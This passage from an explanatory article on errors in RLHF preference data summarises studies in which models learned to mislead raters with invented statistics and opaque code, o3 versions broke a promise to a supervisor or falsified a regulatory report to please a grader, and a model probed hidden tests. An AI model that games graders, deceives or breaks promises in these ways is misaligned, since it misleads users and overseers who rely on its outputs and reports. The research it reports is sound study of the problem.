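| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

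Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. A developer who relied on the raters would have concluded that the models had improved. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only from questions that both versions got wrong. It rose by 24.1 points for reading with the first reward and by 18.3 points for programming. In the worst case, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

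On the programming task, raters put at least as much effort into the later programs as the earlier ones, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the later programs were harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so raters had to rely on their tests, and many wrong programs passed them all. In one example, the later program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The earlier program passed 58% of the official tests, and its clear structure made the bug easy to find. On the reading task, the later arguments were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing.

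Wen and colleagues also trained models with an accurate reward, using the official answers for reading and the full test suite for programming. These models became more accurate, and the false approval rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the problem.

### Objections to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the study and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could not tell whether an argument was true. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the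 question. The model therefore had little chance to earn reward by answering correctly, but could still earn it with arguments that sounded correct. In their reruns of the original code, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models the whole passage. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which they also told to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70%. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen slightly while the reward rose, but this no longer happened.

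But the missing text can't be the whole explanation. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the newer model or the new prompts must have made some difference, but the team couldn't afford the extra runs to find out which.

Wen's team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and that many companies shorten inputs because they can't afford to train on long ones. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't mention either choice. They agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how much this experiment reveals about normal practice. They reran only one of the three setups and did not recruit new raters, so nobody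 has measured false approvals with the problems fixed.

The objections greatly weaken the results of the reading experiment. A reward model that is not given the passage is like a rater who never notices a flaw, so the experiment shows what can happen when nobody checks for errors. A typical reward model is trained on labels from raters who notice some errors, so we can't infer from this experiment how much a normal training run would mislead people.

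The programming result is more convincing, because a hurried rater really might run two easy tests. The training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The result still comes from ten students and one small model, and the increase in the students' error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

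### Learning what the grader rewards

A more capable model might learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. A grader is whatever scores responses during training, such as a reward model or a set of tests. This strategy is hard to detect, because the model behaves exactly like one that serves its users as long as the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals, in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If each copy then tends to write code in the style it learned that the grader prefers, the model gives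 the grader more weight than the users.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three models, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but for the model trained to please users, it gave slightly more weight to the grader than to users on three of four tests. They attribute this to weaker training of that model.

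They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more strongly, whether these conflicted with users' preferences, those of OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional EU law. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but smaller and less certain on the other two. When the grader wasn't involved in the conflict, the model's behaviour changed little during training.

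Another experiment tested the model's honesty when it conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to do the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
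|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it had learned about the grader. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators.

Training a model to cheat also made it favour the grader's coding style more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b favoured that style by 33 percentage points on average, while a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests favoured it by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the figure rose from 2 points to 15.

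The study concerned an automatic code grader, so it isn't direct evidence about mistakes by human raters. It also mainly covered coding tasks and versions of o3 without safety training, so released models may behave differently. Still, it suggests that when checks have predictable gaps, a model may learn to work carefully only where a check is likely, besides picking up a few bad habits of style. More checks of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

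### Finding out what kind of errors a dataset contains

The most useful audit establishes the correct label for a random sample of pairs, then splits the sample by whether the better-written response is also the correct one. Raters who judge only the writing can make the split. Random flips would produce similar error rates in both groups. If raters tend to fall for polish, the rates will differ:

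- error rate if the polished response is correct = (1 − d)(1 − q)
- error rate if the polished response is flawed = (1 − d)q

With the values used earlier (d at 30% and q at 80%), these rates are 14% and 56%. An auditor can recover d and q from the two rates alone. Their sum, 70%, is the share of raters who missed the flaw, and 56/70 gives the 80% of those raters who chose the more polished response. With 100 pairs in each group, the margins of error on the two rates would be about 7 and 10 points.

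An overall accuracy figure would hide this problem. If the polished response is correct in 80% of pairs, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 56%, or 22%. The developer would measure 78% accuracy, even though most labels are wrong in the fifth of pairs where the less polished response is correct.

Checking a random sample shows how common errors are but finds few of them. An AI critic can find more. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, OpenAI's model for criticising code, on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the response alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to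 only 6% of the "flawless" responses.

The two percentages describe different sets of responses. The 24% applies only to responses the critic had flagged, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the "flawless" data was bad. If the critic flagged a tenth of the responses, the confirmed problems would make up 2.4% of the total. Still, reviewers found a problem four times as often when they started from a critique. Part of this difference may come from contractors trusting mistaken critiques. The researchers could have tested for this by mixing in critiques they knew to be wrong.

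Choosing which critiques to follow up also helps. When McAleese and colleagues prioritised critiques that their reward model scored highly, contractors confirmed more problems and saw fewer invented ones. But the team warns that critics could introduce their own consistent biases into the labels, and that these could make the trained model worse.

To check raters' consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some items in a later session, rewording others without changing their meaning, and varying the order of responses. A rater whose answers change may have no stable opinion to record. In the two datasets they examined, this inconsistency shifted ratings in particular directions instead of averaging out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Harm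 is partly a matter of values, so the new verdicts weren't necessarily better.

### Cleaning a dataset

The next step after finding bad labels is to remove or correct them. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 13 automatic cleaning methods. Some ask a language model to label the pairs again, others score the responses with an existing reward model, and the rest apply rules of thumb about data quality.

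*Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and compared how filtering by people and by AI affected a reward model's average benchmark score. The baseline model was trained on a small, carefully filtered dataset. Adding pairs filtered only by AI judges raised its score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while adding pairs filtered by people raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points over AI labelling without those examples.

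The benefit of human checking depended heavily on the help people received. In a second experiment, the same raters worked under three conditions.

| What the raters had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No added pairs | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes on the task and on what a good response needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
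| The full procedure, with search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Under the full procedure, raters had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. The best "human" labels therefore came from people and AI working together. Unassisted raters gained only 0.4 points, which could be noise because the three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The AI judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so AI-only cleaning may work better now.

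In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement over the starting model. But about 290,000 pairs from the cleaned data, or 1.8% of the 16 million collected by then, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

The researchers also reversed the labels on the rejected pairs and put the pairs back, which improved scores at every stage. In the final version, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing random labels should not have helped, so many of the rejected labels were probably wrong.

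Cleaning labels with a reward model can reinforce the errors it learned from them. Suppose a reward model is trained on the labels in the earlier example, where the correct response wins 44% of the time, and learns to always score the polished response higher. Its scores will contradict only the 44% of labels that are right. A developer who reverses those labels ends up with a dataset that is wrong every time polish and correctness conflict.

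The Skywork team reduced this risk by testing each new reward model on pairs that people had verified. Where the reward model was wrong or unsure, the system looked for similar pairs to label next. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred, the number of similar pairs is

- 8, if p is 50% or less
- 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p is higher

A wrong prediction leads to eight new pairs, a correct one made with 60% confidence leads to four, and a correct one made with 90% confidence leads to one. For the large-scale cleaning, the researchers also trained a separate reward model on only human-verified labels and used it as a second check. Both safeguards depend on the verified labels being right, so those labels warrant the most time.

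### Tests and rubrics instead of preferences

For some tasks, a developer can avoid preference labels by basing the training reward on a rule, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. A rubric extends this idea to written answers by listing requirements that an annotator checks one by one. For the canal question, a rubric could require the answer to say that the canal opened in 1914 and that Panama gained full control at the end of 1999. Answer A would fail both requirements, however well it read.

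Reward models that use rubrics perform about as well as good conventional ones. The Skywork paper includes results for LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model that scores responses against written criteria. On RewardBench 2, LMUnit scored 87.2 for factual accuracy and 82.1 overall. Skywork's model, trained on 26 million cleaned pairs, scored 84.6 for factual accuracy and 84.1 overall. Skywork's model is only a ninth of the size of LMUnit, so these scores can't show which method is better.

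Someone still has to decide what tests and rubrics should check. A rubric that covers two dates won't penalise a false construction cost. In Wen's programming experiment, rewarding programs that passed two easy tests produced misleading code, while rewarding programs that passed all the tests improved correctness.

Models can also exploit the tests. Højmark and colleagues cite a METR evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. Developers therefore need to keep the tests where the model can't read or probe them, and inspect some successful solutions by hand.

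Simple rules don't capture many qualities, such as tone or a clear explanation, so most developers will still need preferences for part of the work. They can combine the methods by running the tests and the rubric first, rejecting any response that fails, and asking raters to compare only the responses that pass. This prevents raters from rewarding flaws that the tests catch, although they may still reward flaws that the tests miss.
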